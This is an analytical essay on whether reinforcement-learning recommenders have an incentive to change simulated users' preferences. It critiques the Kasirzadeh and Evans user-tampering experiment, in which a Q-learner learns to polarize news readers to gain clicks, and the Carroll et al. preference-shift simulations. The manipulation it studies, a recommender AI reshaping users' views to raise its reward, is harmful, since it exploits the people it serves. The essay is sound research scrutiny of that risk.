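# Reward assumptions that make steering simulated users profitable by construction

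## When it pays a recommender to change a simulated user's preferences

A recommender system is software that picks videos, news articles, songs or other items to show a particular person from a collection too large to browse. Netflix and YouTube both depend on such systems. Most of them learn from measures of engagement, such as clicks, likes and watch time. What people watch and read affects their tastes and opinions, so a system that selects for engagement may also change its users. Researchers have asked whether training could produce a system that changes users because the changed users click more.

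Much of the evidence on this question comes from simulated users, which are programs that stand in for people and follow stated rules for what they click and how their preferences change. Several research groups have trained recommenders on simulated users and found that the recommenders pushed the users toward stronger or narrower tastes. In many of these simulations, however, the modeller has made users with some preferences more rewarding to serve than users with others. The incentive to change users is then built in before training begins, and a successful training run mostly shows that a competent optimizer can find it. How much we can learn about real recommenders from such a simulation depends on whether real users with some preferences are also more rewarding to serve.

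### Recommendation as a reinforcement learning problem

Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and error. The program acts, receives a number called the reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward in total. *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2023) sets out what a designer must specify to treat recommendation this way. The states describe the situation at each step, and the actions are the items, or bundles of items, that the system can recommend. A reward function turns the user's response into a number, usually by counting clicks or likes. A transition function gives the probability of each possible next state, given the current state and action. A discount factor γ (gamma), between 0 and 1, sets how much future rewards count. A click t steps from now counts γ^t times as much as one now, so at γ = 0.9, a click ten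 steps away counts about 0.35 times as much. A policy is a rule that assigns an action to every state, and learning is a search for the policy with the highest expected discounted total reward.

The transition function represents preference change. Dean and Morgenstern, in *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations* (2022), treat the state as the current user and that user's history on the system, and the transition as the effect of a recommendation on that state. This effect is relevant when a program maximizes total reward over many steps rather than just predicting the next click, because today's recommendation affects what sort of user will be clicking tomorrow.

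The discount factor γ therefore separates myopic recommenders, which count only the current step (γ = 0), from long-horizon recommenders (γ close to 1). In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) trained both kinds on the same simulated users, using γ = 0 and γ = 0.99. They write that commercial recommenders have traditionally been myopic, but that training for long-term engagement was a growing trend by 2022, with notable work from YouTube and Meta.

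The word "state" can mean either the record of behaviour that a real system stores, such as a table of recent clicks by topic and time window, or whatever drives the user's next click, which the system never observes. Kasirzadeh and Evans give the example of two students, Alice and Bob, who have each clicked on the same three articles about politics at their university. Alice is interested in politics, while Bob clicked because his friends were in the cover photos. The system's records of the two are identical, yet Alice is more likely to click on an article about federal politics. In a simulation, the preference state is the set of hidden variables inside the simulated user that describe what it currently likes or believes. The rule by which recommendations change those variables is the user's preference dynamics.

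Hidden preferences are also the main reason for simulating users. Carroll and colleagues point out that a fixed log of past interactions cannot show how people would respond to a recommender that has not been deployed, and that real interactions never reveal people's true preferences, so estimates cannot be checked against them. In a simulation, researchers can observe both the responses and the true preferences. But somebody had to write every fact about the simulated user into the program, including how often it clicks as a moderate and as a zealot.

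### Russell's claim about predictable users

The best-known statement of the worry is in Stuart Russell's *Human Compatible* (2019), which considers social media algorithms that choose content to maximize the probability of a click. Russell argues that the solution is to "change the user's preferences so that they become more predictable", rather than simply to show people things they already like to click on. The system can then feed these users items they are likely to click on. On his account, people with more extreme political views tend to be more predictable in what they click on. The algorithm therefore learns to modify the user's mind, as it would any other part of its environment.

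Russell went on to list consequences that include the resurgence of fascism and potentially the end of NATO. Those are large effects to attribute to click-through rates, and research on what social media causes remains inconclusive. According to *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research* (2025), observational studies often find worrying associations, while randomized trials tend to find small, conflicting or null effects. But the mechanism can be sound even if it didn't cause everything Russell listed, and the simulations try to reproduce only the mechanism.

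Russell says in an endnote that simple supervised learning, which fits a model to past examples, may not have the effect unless the operator also runs A/B tests, which compare versions of the system on live users. He says reinforcement learning will have the effect, as will bandit algorithms, which learn by trying options and recording the reward from each. To have the effect, both need some representation of the user's state, either explicit or in the form of an interaction history.

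A user who never clicks on anything is perfectly predictable but generates no engagement. Two different assumptions can link predictability to engagement. The first is that the recommender has incomplete information about what users like, so it wastes fewer recommendations on users whose preferences are easier to infer. The second is that some users click on their favourite items more often than other users click on theirs, which may be true even when the recommender has complete information about them. A simulation can contain either assumption without the other.

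The passage relies on the claim that some users click more than others. Russell concedes in an aside that there may be some category of articles that die-hard centrists are likely to click on, but says it is hard to imagine what the category consists of. Much of the argument depends on this aside. If centrists click on some articles as reliably as partisans click on theirs, and the recommender can find those articles, then it gains nothing by turning a centrist into a partisan. Whether such articles exist is an empirical question, and the difficulty of imagining them does not settle it.

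Russell's later wording is closer to the point. His essay *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* still describes algorithms as learning to make people's clicks more predictable, but it ends with a concern about systems that have an incentive to make human preferences "easier to satisfy". *If We Succeed* (Russell, 2022) uses the same phrase for a machine that gradually molds a person's preferences by subtly influencing the environment. Carroll and colleagues, including Russell, also study this. They suggest that some preferences might be easier to satisfy than others because more content may be available for them, or because strong preferences for a particular type of content may produce more engagement than neutral ones.

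### Best attainable engagement

Both reasons are claims about a single quantity. Let r(s, i) be the engagement that a recommender can expect from showing item i to a user in preference state s. The best attainable engagement in state s is the highest value that any available item can reach:

c(s) = max over items i of r(s, i)

More content raises c(s) because the best of many items tends to be better than the best of a few. If the appeal of each item to its intended audience were a random draw between 0 and 1, the best of three items would score 0.75 on average and the best of ninety-nine would score 0.99. Stronger reactions raise c(s) more directly. Carroll and colleagues write engagement as the product of a preference vector and an item vector. If items of standard length exist in every direction, the best attainable value is then just the length of the preference vector, and a user with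 weak preferences has a short one. (Their own simulated users all have preferences of equal length, so the difference between users in their experiments has another source.)

A simulation is coupled if the best attainable engagement, c(s), differs between preference states. Its decoupled version is the same simulation with c(s) made equal in every state. Preferences still matter in the decoupled version. For example, chess fans and opera fans may each click on their best video half the time, but a recommender that confuses them will still do badly. Decoupling also leaves the users' preference dynamics unchanged, so they are as easy to influence as before. It removes only the advantage of having one kind of user rather than another.

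Steering means choosing recommendations because of the preference state they will produce. The alternative is matching, which is what an ideal myopic recommender does. At each step, it shows an item that reaches c(s) for the user's current state and ignores what happens to the user afterwards. The central result is that without coupling, under some conditions, no strategy does better than matching.

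Suppose that c(s) has the same value c in every preference state, that the recommender observes the state, that a best item is always available, and that the interaction lasts T steps whatever the recommender shows. Take any policy at all, however far-sighted. At step t the user is in some state s_t and the policy shows some item i_t. By the definition of a maximum,

r(s_t, i_t) ≤ c(s_t) = c

Summing this bound over the steps, with step t weighted by γ^t, shows that the expected total is at most c × (1 + γ + γ² + … + γ^(T−1)). Matching gives a reward of exactly c at every step, whatever the user's current preferences are, so it reaches this maximum and no steering policy does better.

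The proof assumes nothing about the preference dynamics. However malleable the simulated users are, even if they polarize after one partisan headline, steering them doesn't increase the recommender's return, whatever the length of the horizon. For any γ above zero, a policy that has some chance of showing a less-than-best item along the way falls strictly short of the bound, because no later state gives a reward above c to make up the loss.

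It helps to see what changes when c(s) varies. With no discounting, the engagement that any policy collects is

sum of c(s_t) − sum of [c(s_t) − r(s_t, i_t)]

The sum on the left depends only on which preference states the user passes through. The sum on the right is the shortfall, the engagement the recommender gives up by showing something other than the best item for the moment. A recommender that steers users with unpopular items accepts a shortfall now to reach states with a higher c(s) later. In a decoupled simulation, the left-hand sum is the same for every policy, so any shortfall only reduces total engagement.

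The same reasoning limits the gain from steering when there is coupling. If the highest and lowest values of c(s) differ by D, the total reward is at most T times the highest value under any policy and at least T times the lowest under matching. Steering can therefore gain at most T × D over matching. For example, if c(s) varies by a hundredth of a click per step across preference states, steering can gain at most a hundredth of a click per step, whatever else the modeller assumes.

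Coupling alone does not make steering worthwhile. The recommender must also be able to move the user without giving up too much reward, and early enough to benefit from the change. Matching may already move the user to the most rewarding states, in which case steering adds nothing. The result also depends on its conditions. An incentive to change users can remain even when best attainable engagement is equal if the recommender has to guess at the preference state, if good items run out, or if some users stay longer than others.

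A state may have several best items, and these may affect the user differently. Suppose that two articles are equally likely to get a click from a neutral reader, that no other article does better, and that one leaves the reader's views unchanged while the other shifts them a little. In the decoupled version, a policy that always shows the first article gets exactly the same reward as one that always shows the second, so which one a learner settles on may depend on its starting point or on noise in training. Someone watching only the simulated reader's opinions could see them move steadily to one side and wrongly conclude that this shift increases the recommender's reward.

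### A conversion that takes three steps

A small example with invented numbers shows how much the assumption matters. A user starts out neutral, and the best item for a neutral user gets a click with probability 0.5. The recommender can convert this user into one with concentrated tastes, whose best item gets a click with probability 0.7. Conversion takes three steps, during which the recommender must show items that the still-neutral user clicks with probability only 0.2. Matching items to a neutral user's current tastes leaves the user neutral, and a converted user stays converted.

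Over ten steps, matching yields 10 × 0.5 = 5.0 clicks, while steering yields 3 × 0.2 + 7 × 0.7 = 5.5. Steering gets 0.3 fewer clicks than matching at each of the first three steps, a shortfall of 0.9, then 0.2 more at each of the remaining seven, a gain of 1.4. It takes four and a half steps after the conversion to make up the shortfall, so steering yields fewer clicks than matching in interactions of up to seven steps and more in longer ones.

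The example can be decoupled by setting both best click rates to 0.5. The same items still move the same user in three steps. Matching still earns 5.0, but steering earns 3 × 0.2 + 7 × 0.5 = 4.1, and extending the interaction never recovers the 0.9 shortfall. Steering also falls short at a higher common rate. With both rates at 0.7, matching earns 7.0 and steering 5.5.

| Best click rate, neutral / concentrated | Matching, ten steps | Steering, ten steps |
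|---|---|---|
| 0.5 / 0.7 (coupled) | 5.0 | 5.5 |
| 0.5 / 0.5 (decoupled) | 5.0 | 4.1 |
| 0.7 / 0.7 (decoupled) | 7.0 | 5.5 |

Reinforcement learners usually discount, so it is worth finding the value of γ at which steering begins to pay. Let the interaction run on without a fixed end. Matching is then worth 0.5 / (1 − γ). Steering earns 0.2 per step for three steps and 0.7 per step from then on, which is worth

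[0.2 × (1 − γ³) + 0.7 × γ³] / (1 − γ)

After the common factor cancels, steering is better when 0.2 + 0.5γ³ > 0.5, or γ³ > 0.6, which requires γ above about 0.843. A myopic recommender (γ = 0) therefore never steers the user, and neither does one with γ = 0.8.

The general version shows which quantities matter. Let a be the neutral user's best click rate, b the concentrated user's, d the lower rate during conversion, and k the number of steps that conversion takes. Steering beats matching when

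γ^k > (a − d) / (b − d)

If b = a, the right-hand side is 1, and no discount factor below 1 satisfies the condition, which matches the equal-engagement result. If b is larger than a, a γ close enough to 1 always satisfies it. A modeller who makes engagement depend on preferences and trains a recommender with a high enough γ should therefore expect steering, provided the algorithm finds the steering policy.

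The more steps it takes to change a user's preferences, the less likely a recommender is to gain from doing so. With the click rates of the example, a recommender with γ = 0.9 gains from conversions that take up to four steps, and one with γ = 0.99 from conversions that take up to fifty. *Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems* (2022) considers the case in which each recommendation shifts a user so little that a very large number are needed, and notes that this introduces the difficulties of reinforcement learning over long horizons. A gain that arrives hundreds of steps after the recommendations that produced it is small once discounted and hard to learn from.

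An early post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing users' preferences?*, accepted that a sufficiently sophisticated system would behave as Russell described, but doubted that existing ones did. It argued that this was hard to do, and that noise and the much larger gain from showing people what they already like would swamp any gain from making them more predictable. The example supports part of this argument by showing that steering has less advantage when the recommender is good at finding what neutral users enjoy. If the neutral user's best click rate rises from 0.5 to 0.6, steering yields 5.5 clicks over ten steps and not steering yields 6.0, even though coupling remains.

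The post also distinguishes changing what people want from telling them what exists. A recommender that introduces someone to a new channel may get clicks on later videos without altering the person's tastes. Simulations rarely separate the two, since learning about new content and changing tastes can both appear as movement in the preference state. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that what they call preferences is only a hidden variable behind momentary behaviour, and that it may not capture what people want in the long run. A profitable change in a simulated preference state therefore doesn't necessarily represent manipulation.

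### Drift, gain and learning

When a simulated population ends up with different preferences from those it began with, there are three questions to ask: whether the users' preferences drift, whether the recommender gains from the drift, and whether the algorithm learns to seek that gain. Reports of these experiments tend to treat these as one question, but a yes to one doesn't answer the other two.

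Drift is preference change that recommendations cause, whether or not the recommender gains from it. It requires only that users respond to what they see. *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users* (2024) studies a bandit algorithm that assumes each user's preferences never change, paired with users whose preferences do change in response to its recommendations. The algorithm cannot be steering these users, because it doesn't represent a future preference state to steer toward. In the experiments of Carroll and colleagues, the myopic recommender also moved simulated users in the same direction as the long-horizon one, though less strongly. Drift may be bad for people, and on a real platform it may matter more than steering does, but it isn't evidence that the recommender has an incentive to change preferences.

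Even drift is difficult to establish with real users. *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (2022) observes that when a system keeps learning as it operates, it is hard to tell whether it has learned about its users, the users have changed, or it has taught them to behave in ways that serve its objective. Drift is easier to establish in a simulation, because the modeller can see the users' preferences directly and rerun the same users with a different recommender.

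A recommender gains from steering if the best steering policy collects more total engagement than matching collects from the same users. A causal route from recommendations to preferences to clicks is not enough to establish this. Kasirzadeh and Evans analyse that route with causal influence diagrams, which are graphs with arrows from a system's decisions, through the variables they affect, to its rewards. They say that a system has an instrumental goal to change a user's preferences if it can change them and the change raises its expected reward, and they call user tampering "learnable" where such a goal exists. The arrows establish at most that the system can influence preferences and that preferences affect clicks. Both are still true in a decoupled simulation, which has the same diagram even though steering gains nothing over matching there. Whether the change raises the reward depends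 on the numbers, above all on c(s).

Even when a recommender could gain from changing preferences, it must still learn to do so, as Kasirzadeh and Evans also recognize. They say a trained recommender "exploits" user tampering if, in some state, it recommends something different from what the same training would have led it to recommend in a world where recommendations didn't affect preferences. They report that a recommender they trained by Q-learning, a standard reinforcement learning method, does exploit tampering on simulated readers of political news. This comparison is useful because it tests what the algorithm does rather than what it could do in principle. However, two training runs may settle on different items that yield the same reward, and the definition would then count the difference as exploitation even though the recommender gains nothing from it. Comparing the recommender's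 total engagement with that of matching would identify such cases.

The three answers can differ. A myopic recommender in a coupled simulation may happen to move its users into the most rewarding states, and so gain from a drift it was not optimizing for. A long-horizon recommender may fail to learn a shift that would increase its reward, because training was too short or because its record of the user does not reveal which users' preferences have changed. The result also depends on the modellers' choices. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that they chose their experimental setup so that a reinforcement learner would act on its incentives to manipulate preferences, and that not all real settings will necessarily have that property.

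## The user-tampering simulation: a Q-learner that polarizes its users

Kasirzadeh and Evans published their paper on user tampering in 2023, after releasing a first version in 2021 as Evans and Kasirzadeh. They first argue formally that almost any commercially viable media recommender built entirely on reinforcement learning can learn to manipulate its users. They then demonstrate this in an experiment with five simulated readers of political news. The simulation closely follows Russell's account, in that the recommender makes its users more partisan and then gets clicks by exploiting their partisanship. The formal argument supports a weaker conclusion than the one they draw, and the experimental result depends on which click rate changes when a reader becomes polarized.

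### Reading incentives from a diagram

The formal argument uses causal influence diagrams, in which squares stand for decisions, diamonds for rewards, and circles for other relevant variables. A solid arrow means that the second node may depend on the first. A dashed arrow into a decision shows what the decision-maker knows at that point.

Kasirzadeh and Evans start with a diagram of what the system itself handles: its record of the user's behaviour, its recommendation and its reward. They then add a circle for the interests that the record fails to capture, because Alice and Bob, the two students, have identical records but different interests. An arrow runs from each recommendation to the user's later interests, because reading changes people, and another runs from those interests to the next entry in the record, because interests affect clicks. The reward depends on the record. The finished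 diagram therefore contains a path from recommendation to interests to clicks to reward, which recurs at every step.

The rule for reading an incentive off such a path comes from Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*. They say that a system has an instrumental control incentive on a variable if its decision affects its reward by way of that variable. The exact definition involves a thought experiment. Suppose that an optimal recommender shows a certain post. Leave the post as it is, but give the user the opinion that some other post, d, would have produced. Let U be the total reward, X the user's opinion, and X_d the opinion that post d would have produced. There is an instrumental control incentive on X if, for every optimal policy and given what the recommender knows,

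E[U with X replaced by X_d] ≠ E[U]

Everitt and colleagues prove that a diagram "admits" such an incentive exactly when it has a directed path from the decision through X to the reward. (The theorem covers a single decision. For a series of recommendations, one can treat the choice of the whole policy as the decision.)

The theorem is most informative when there is no path, because the incentive is then absent whatever the numbers are, and this makes the diagrams useful to designers. Everitt and colleagues suggest rewarding a recommender for the clicks that a separate model predicts from the user's original opinions, rather than for actual clicks. Changing the user's opinions then has no effect on the reward. The prediction must leave out the effect of earlier posts on the user, so a designer might train the model on posts that users saw one at a time.

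When there is a path, the theorem shows only that the incentive exists for at least one choice of numbers. *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020) proves an earlier version by constructing such a case. Every variable in it is 0 or 1, each variable on the path copies the one before it, and all the others are 0. For a recommender, this describes a user whose opinion always matches the last post and who clicks exactly when that opinion is 1. A recommender serving this user would have an incentive to control the user's opinions, but the same diagram can also be drawn for users who behave very differently.

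### The sign and size of an incentive

The definition uses "≠" rather than ">", so an incentive to influence opinions need not be an incentive to change them. Three readers who fit the same diagram can give the recommender different incentives. Suppose a left-wing reader clicks on 40% of left-wing articles and few others, and each right-wing article moderates the reader a little and cuts that 40% by a twentieth. Replacing the reader's opinion with the one a right-wing article would have produced lowers expected clicks. This satisfies the definition, but the recommender's incentive is to leave the reader's opinions alone. If each right-wing article instead raised the 40% by a twentieth, the recommender might gain by polarizing the reader. If right-wing articles changed the reader's opinions but not the 40%, a recommender that showed only left-wing articles would get the same reward either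 way and have no incentive to influence opinions.

The diagram doesn't give the size of the incentive either. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge in their discussion that their results hold even when the quantitative relationships between the variables are unknown, so the results can't be used to compare the strength of different incentives.

Kasirzadeh and Evans argue that almost any recommender that plans ahead can learn to tamper, because it has an instrumental goal to change its users' interests. Such a recommender must record how the user responded to earlier recommendations. Recommendations affect the user's interests, which in turn affect this record. They write that these dependencies imply instrumental goals at nearly every step, except the first and the last. A designer could avoid the problem only by not rewarding engagement or by building a recommender that doesn't plan ahead.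 Kasirzadeh and Evans think that a commercial platform won't stop rewarding engagement, and that giving up planning removes the reason for using reinforcement learning.

It is a mistake to infer an instrumental goal from the dependencies in the diagram. The paper's definition of an instrumental goal also requires that changing the variable increase the reward, and a path in the diagram cannot establish that. The paper's experiment includes a counterexample. One of the five simulated readers is a centrist whose preferences no recommendation can change. The general diagram still covers this reader, because an arrow means only that one variable may depend on another, but the recommender cannot increase its reward by trying to change this reader's preferences.

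Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) repeat the stronger claim in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*. They cite the diagram as showing that reinforcement learning recommenders "will have incentives" to influence preferences, and they treat the path itself as the incentive. They add that a system may fail to act on an incentive, and that a system that can barely affect people will probably have no incentive to change them. These caveats account for how hard people are to influence, but not for how much more they engage once their preferences have changed.

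Another part of the formal argument holds up better. Remedies already existed for reward tampering, in which a system alters the function that scores its own performance. Kasirzadeh and Evans point out that a recommender which changes its users leaves that function alone and changes the world it scores. The remedies they review require that no direct arrow run from the protected variable to the next recorded state. A recommender needs that arrow, because a record that revealed nothing about the user's interests would be useless for choosing articles. Their conclusion that these remedies do not carry over is right, but whether a given recommender needs a remedy still depends on the numbers.

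### Five readers and thirty articles

The experiment supplies numbers. There are three news sources: left-wing, centrist and right-wing. In each episode the recommender makes 30 recommendations to one simulated reader, who clicks with a probability that depends on the source. Kasirzadeh and Evans trained it on five readers, who start with these click probabilities:

| Reader | Left-wing | Centrist | Right-wing |
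|---|---|---|---|
| Strong left | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Moderate left | 0.3 | 0.25 | 0.1 |
| Centrist | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Moderate right | 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.3 |
| Strong right | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.4 |

Each click earns one point. The discount factor is 0.999, so a click on the last recommendation still counts about 97% as much as a click on the first. The recommender observes six counters but never the click probabilities. The counters record how many articles it has shown from each source and how many of those the reader clicked.

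When a left-wing reader is shown a right-wing article, the reader's click rate on left-wing articles is multiplied by a "polarisation factor". The same happens in reverse for right-wing readers, and no other kind of recommendation changes a reader's click rates. The first version of the paper draws the factor at random from between 1.01 and 1.10, with an average of 1.055, while the published version gives no range. Click rates are capped at 0.75. The authors call this cap arbitrary and say they added it because a user who clicked on every post from their own side seemed unrealistic.

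The rule draws on research by the sociologist Christopher Bail and colleagues, who found that exposure to the opposing side on social media can increase political polarization. Kasirzadeh and Evans say their version is a significant simplification. It also goes beyond the finding, because we can't infer from people's views moving further apart whether they click on their own side more often, on the other side less often, or both.

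The paper trains its recommender by Q-learning, which keeps a table estimating the total reward that will follow each combination of state and action. After each recommendation, the algorithm moves the relevant entry toward the reward it just received plus the discounted value of the best entry for the next state. Each episode uses a randomly drawn reader, and the recommender isn't told which one. The paper uses this method rather than the neural-network version that a real platform would use because, it says, Q-learning with a table provably converges toward the optimal policy. The aim was to find out whether the recommender could find a better policy by tampering than it could otherwise achieve.

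The proof of convergence doesn't quite apply here. It assumes that the recorded state and the recommendation together fix the probabilities of what happens next. In this simulation those probabilities also depend on who the reader is and how far the reader's click rate has already risen, and the counters reveal neither. They also don't record the order of events, so a click before the reader was polarized looks the same as one after. The counters can take nearly two million combinations of values, and the algorithm has to learn about each one from experience. The algorithm was therefore not guaranteed to find the best policy.

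### What the recommender learned

Kasirzadeh and Evans ran the trained recommender for 10,000 episodes with each reader and plotted how often it chose each source at each step. With the two left-wing readers, it spends roughly the first quarter of the episode showing centrist and left-wing articles, which help to identify the reader. In the second quarter, it shows mostly right-wing articles, although these readers seldom click on them. In the second half, it shows mostly left-wing articles, which the readers now click on more often. With right-wing readers, it does the reverse. Retraining the recommender several times produced the same policy, with small variations.

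The centrist reader gets a mixture of sources roughly in proportion to the initial click rates. The paper's explanation is that recommendations cannot change the centrist. This explains why there is no polarization phase, but not why the recommender mixes sources. A recommender that had identified the reader as the centrist would show centrist articles all 30 times and get 12 clicks on average, compared with 9 for an exactly proportional mixture. The recommender had probably either not yet identified the reader or not finished learning what to recommend.

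The recommender was then tested on four simulated readers that were not used in training. Two were more extreme partisans, who click on half of the articles from their own side and 5% of the rest. The other two were "anti-centrists", who prefer either partisan source to the centre. One of these clicks on 20% of left-wing articles, 5% of centrist ones and 35% of right-wing ones. The same three phases appeared.

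For comparison, the authors plotted the rewards of two simpler recommenders. One always picks sources at random. The other, which they call a crude baseline, picks at random for the first ten recommendations, then always chooses the source with the highest click rate so far in the episode. The baseline earned about as much reward as the trained recommender. The authors think this makes the result more worrying, because training led to a policy that exploited tampering even though avoiding it would have sacrificed little reward.

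### Where the extra clicks come from

In this simulation, each opposing article shown to a partisan reader raises the reader's click rate on articles from their own side, up to a cap, and lowers no other click rate. That own-side rate is the best engagement attainable from the reader, so showing opposing articles raises the attainable engagement.

We calculated the figures below ourselves to show how much the coupling is worth. We applied the paper's rule with the average factor of 1.055 instead of random draws, ignored the slight discounting, and assumed that the recommender knows which reader it is serving.

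For the strong-left reader, a right-wing article gets a click with probability 0.1 where a left-wing one would have had 0.4, so it costs 0.3 clicks. It also raises the left-wing click rate from 0.4 to 0.422, which adds 0.022 clicks to each later left-wing article. Since 0.3 / 0.022 is about 13.6, the article pays for itself if at least 14 recommendations remain after it. Now suppose that the recommender shows n right-wing articles and then left-wing ones to the end. As long as the click rate stays below the cap, it can expect

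0.1 × n + (30 − n) × 0.4 × 1.055^n

clicks. The best choice is n = 11, which raises the left-wing click rate to 0.72 and earns about 14.8 clicks. Showing left-wing articles throughout earns 12. With random draws the gain is slightly smaller, because the cap cuts off the highest click rates.

Polarizing the other partisan readers also increases total clicks. For a moderate reader, the best plan starts with 14 opposing articles and raises the total from 9.0 to 11.6. Among the readers whose click rates appear above, the gain is largest for the right-wing anti-centrist, from 10.5 to 14.7. This reader already clicks on a fifth of left-wing articles, so showing each one gives up only 0.15 clicks.

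These gains are sensitive to numbers that nobody has measured. If the average factor were 1.0275, half the original increase, the best plan for the strong-left reader would gain only 0.02 clicks over the whole episode. Below about 1.026, not even one opposing article would be worth showing. With the original factor and a cap of 0.5, the gain would fall from 2.8 clicks to 1.3. With a discount factor below about 0.94, the recommender would do best to show the strong-left reader only left-wing articles. None of these changes would alter the causal influence diagram.

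### The same readers without the coupling

We can decouple the simulation by having each right-wing article divide the strong-left reader's click rates on the two non-left sources by 1.055 and leave the left-wing rate at 0.4. After 11 such articles, the reader clicks on left-wing articles with probability 0.4 and on each of the other sources with probability 0.055. Under the original rule, the same 11 articles raise the left-wing rate to 0.72 and leave the other two at 0.1. The reader becomes equally one-sided under either rule. If the reader saw equal numbers of articles from the three sources, left-wing ones would receive 67% of the clicks at the start and 78% after the 11 articles.

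But in the decoupled version, each right-wing article gets at least 0.3 fewer clicks than a left-wing one and doesn't increase later clicks. Showing 11 right-wing articles and then 19 left-wing ones gets about 8.5 clicks, while showing 30 left-wing articles gets 12. This is an instance of the equal-engagement result, applied to each reader separately. The strong-left reader still clicks more than the moderate one, but no recommendation turns one into the other or changes either reader's best click rate.

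The same method can roughly estimate clicks for recommenders that start with no information about the reader. The table shows the expected clicks from the strong-left reader over 30 recommendations. "Identifying" means showing four left-wing and three centrist articles, and every strategy is assumed to settle on the correct side afterwards.

| Strategy | Original rule | Decoupled rule |
|---|---|---|
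| Left-wing throughout | 12.0 | 12.0 |
| 11 right-wing, then 19 left-wing | 14.8 | 8.5 |
| 7 identifying, then 23 left-wing | 11.1 | 11.1 |
| 7 identifying, 8 right-wing, then 15 left-wing | 11.9 | 8.6 |
| 10 at random, then 20 left-wing | 11.7 | 10.0 |

The fourth strategy is a simplified version of what the trained recommender did. After seven recommendations spent identifying the reader, the best plan for the remaining 23 starts with seven or eight right-wing articles, about the length of the polarization phase that Kasirzadeh and Evans observed. The learned policy therefore looks close to the best response to their rule. The polarization phase gains about 0.8 clicks under the original rule and loses about 2.5 under the decoupled one.

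The last row is an idealized form of the crude baseline, and it suggests why the baseline did so well. A third of the baseline's random recommendations to the strong-left reader are right-wing articles, and these raise the left-wing click rate to about 0.48 before the baseline starts to favour any source. This accidental polarization earns it about 1.7 more clicks than the decoupled version. Kasirzadeh and Evans acknowledge that such a policy may make a handful of polarizing recommendations by chance, but they do not discuss how much of its reward comes from them. Because the baseline gains clicks from unplanned shifts in readers' preferences, its similar reward is poor evidence that a recommender could have earned as much while leaving those preferences alone.

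A recommender trained on the decoupled version would probably still show a few opposing articles early on, because a click on one helps identify the reader, but it should stop once it has identified the reader. In the original experiment, most of the opposing articles come after the identification phase, which is good evidence that they serve another purpose there.

Both rules make readers more one-sided, so neither is a better representation of what Bail and colleagues found. Choosing between them requires evidence about how polarization changes real users' clicks.

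### Did the recommender exploit tampering?

Checking whether the recommender exploits tampering, in Kasirzadeh and Evans's sense, requires a second recommender trained the same way on readers whose click rates stay fixed. Kasirzadeh and Evans don't report one. They infer exploitation from the pattern of recommendations, arguing that nothing else would explain why the recommender shows left-wing readers so many right-wing articles.

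The inference is probably correct. With fixed click rates, the eight right-wing articles in the stylized policy would lose 2.4 clicks and bring no later benefit, so a well-trained recommender would drop them. The centrist reader also serves as a partial control, since the polarization phase is missing for the one reader who cannot be polarized. But the same policy serves the centrist, and it was trained mostly on readers who do change. Training a recommender only on readers whose click rates stay fixed would have shown directly how many of the opposing articles served to identify the reader and how many were errors in learning.

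*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) offers another test and adapts Kasirzadeh and Evans's recommender example to illustrate its ideas. Under this test, roughly, a system intends an outcome if it would change its behaviour once that outcome was guaranteed. Someone who waters a plant to make it grow would stop if the plant were certain to grow anyway. To apply the test here, one would make the strong-left reader's click rate rise to 0.72 whatever the recommender showed, and then retrain the recommender. If the right-wing articles disappeared, the rise in the click rate was the reason the recommender had shown them.

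Ties complicate this test, as they do the comparison of training runs. In Ward and colleagues' example, a user likes either comedy or drama but will also watch anything addictive, so a recommender that matches the user's taste and one that always shows addictive content both get a perfect score. A change from one to the other after retraining would not be evidence about incentives. To prove that their behavioural test agrees with a definition based on the system's beliefs and goals, they therefore assume that the system prefers one policy to another only if the first earns strictly more. A Q-learner is not guaranteed to satisfy this assumption. Ward and colleagues' theorem linking intention to diagrams has the same limit as the earlier theorems, because a path means only that some choice of numbers would produce the intention.

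Kasirzadeh and Evans anticipate part of the objection about coupling. They write that they wanted an environment in which to test the hypothesis, not an accurate simulation of polarization, so they introduced a causal effect that the recommender could use to gain reward. This is a fair defence of the experiment. It shows that a simple learner, which sees only six counters, can learn to give up clicks for a quarter of an episode to gain more in the second half, and can work out which direction to push each reader. One could reasonably have doubted that beforehand. A recommender facing a real incentive of this kind might learn a similar strategy.

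The defence does not extend to the paper's conclusions. The paper says that the simulation affirms user tampering as a serious safety concern and, together with the formal argument, shows that tampering is "almost unavoidably learnable" for commercially viable systems of this type. These conclusions require the incentive to exist outside the simulation. The experiment can't provide evidence that it does, because the incentive was written into the simulated readers, and the diagrams can't provide it either. Training the same learner on the decoupled rule would have shown that the result depends on how the readers were written, and would have required only a small change to them.

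The paper predicts the same problem outside politics, and one of its examples states the assumption directly. Posts about a singer get unusually high engagement on a platform, perhaps because fans like to talk in the comments. The recommender therefore shows the singer to people with no interest in the music, and some of them become fans. The recommender gains from this only because the singer's fans engage more with posts about the singer than other people do with posts about their own favourites.

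## A preference-shift simulation in which some users choose less randomly

Kasirzadeh and Evans made polarized readers more profitable by raising their click rates directly. The simulation that Carroll and colleagues published in 2022 also makes some users more profitable, though less obviously. Its users all like their favourite items equally, but some choose more randomly than others from what the recommender shows. Those who choose less randomly end up with items that suit them better, which the simulation counts as higher engagement. A long-horizon recommender trained on these users learned to move them toward the preferences at which people choose least randomly.

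### Preferences as directions on a circle

The simulation represents a user's preferences, u, and each item, x, as two-dimensional vectors of length 1. Engagement is their inner product, which equals the cosine of the angle between them. It is 1 when the vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles, and −1 when they point in opposite directions. In their conference slides, Carroll and colleagues labelled the preference axis with "sensationalized news" and "dry journalism", but the labels don't affect the model.

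At each step the recommender shows a slate, which is a feed described by the share of items pointing in each direction. The user has to pick one item and cannot leave. The probability of picking item x is proportional to

(share of x in the slate) × e^(β x·u)

This is a logit choice rule, in which the parameter β sets how strongly preferences affect the choice. At β = 0, the user ignores preferences and so picks common items most often. As β grows, the user more reliably picks the item they like best in the slate.

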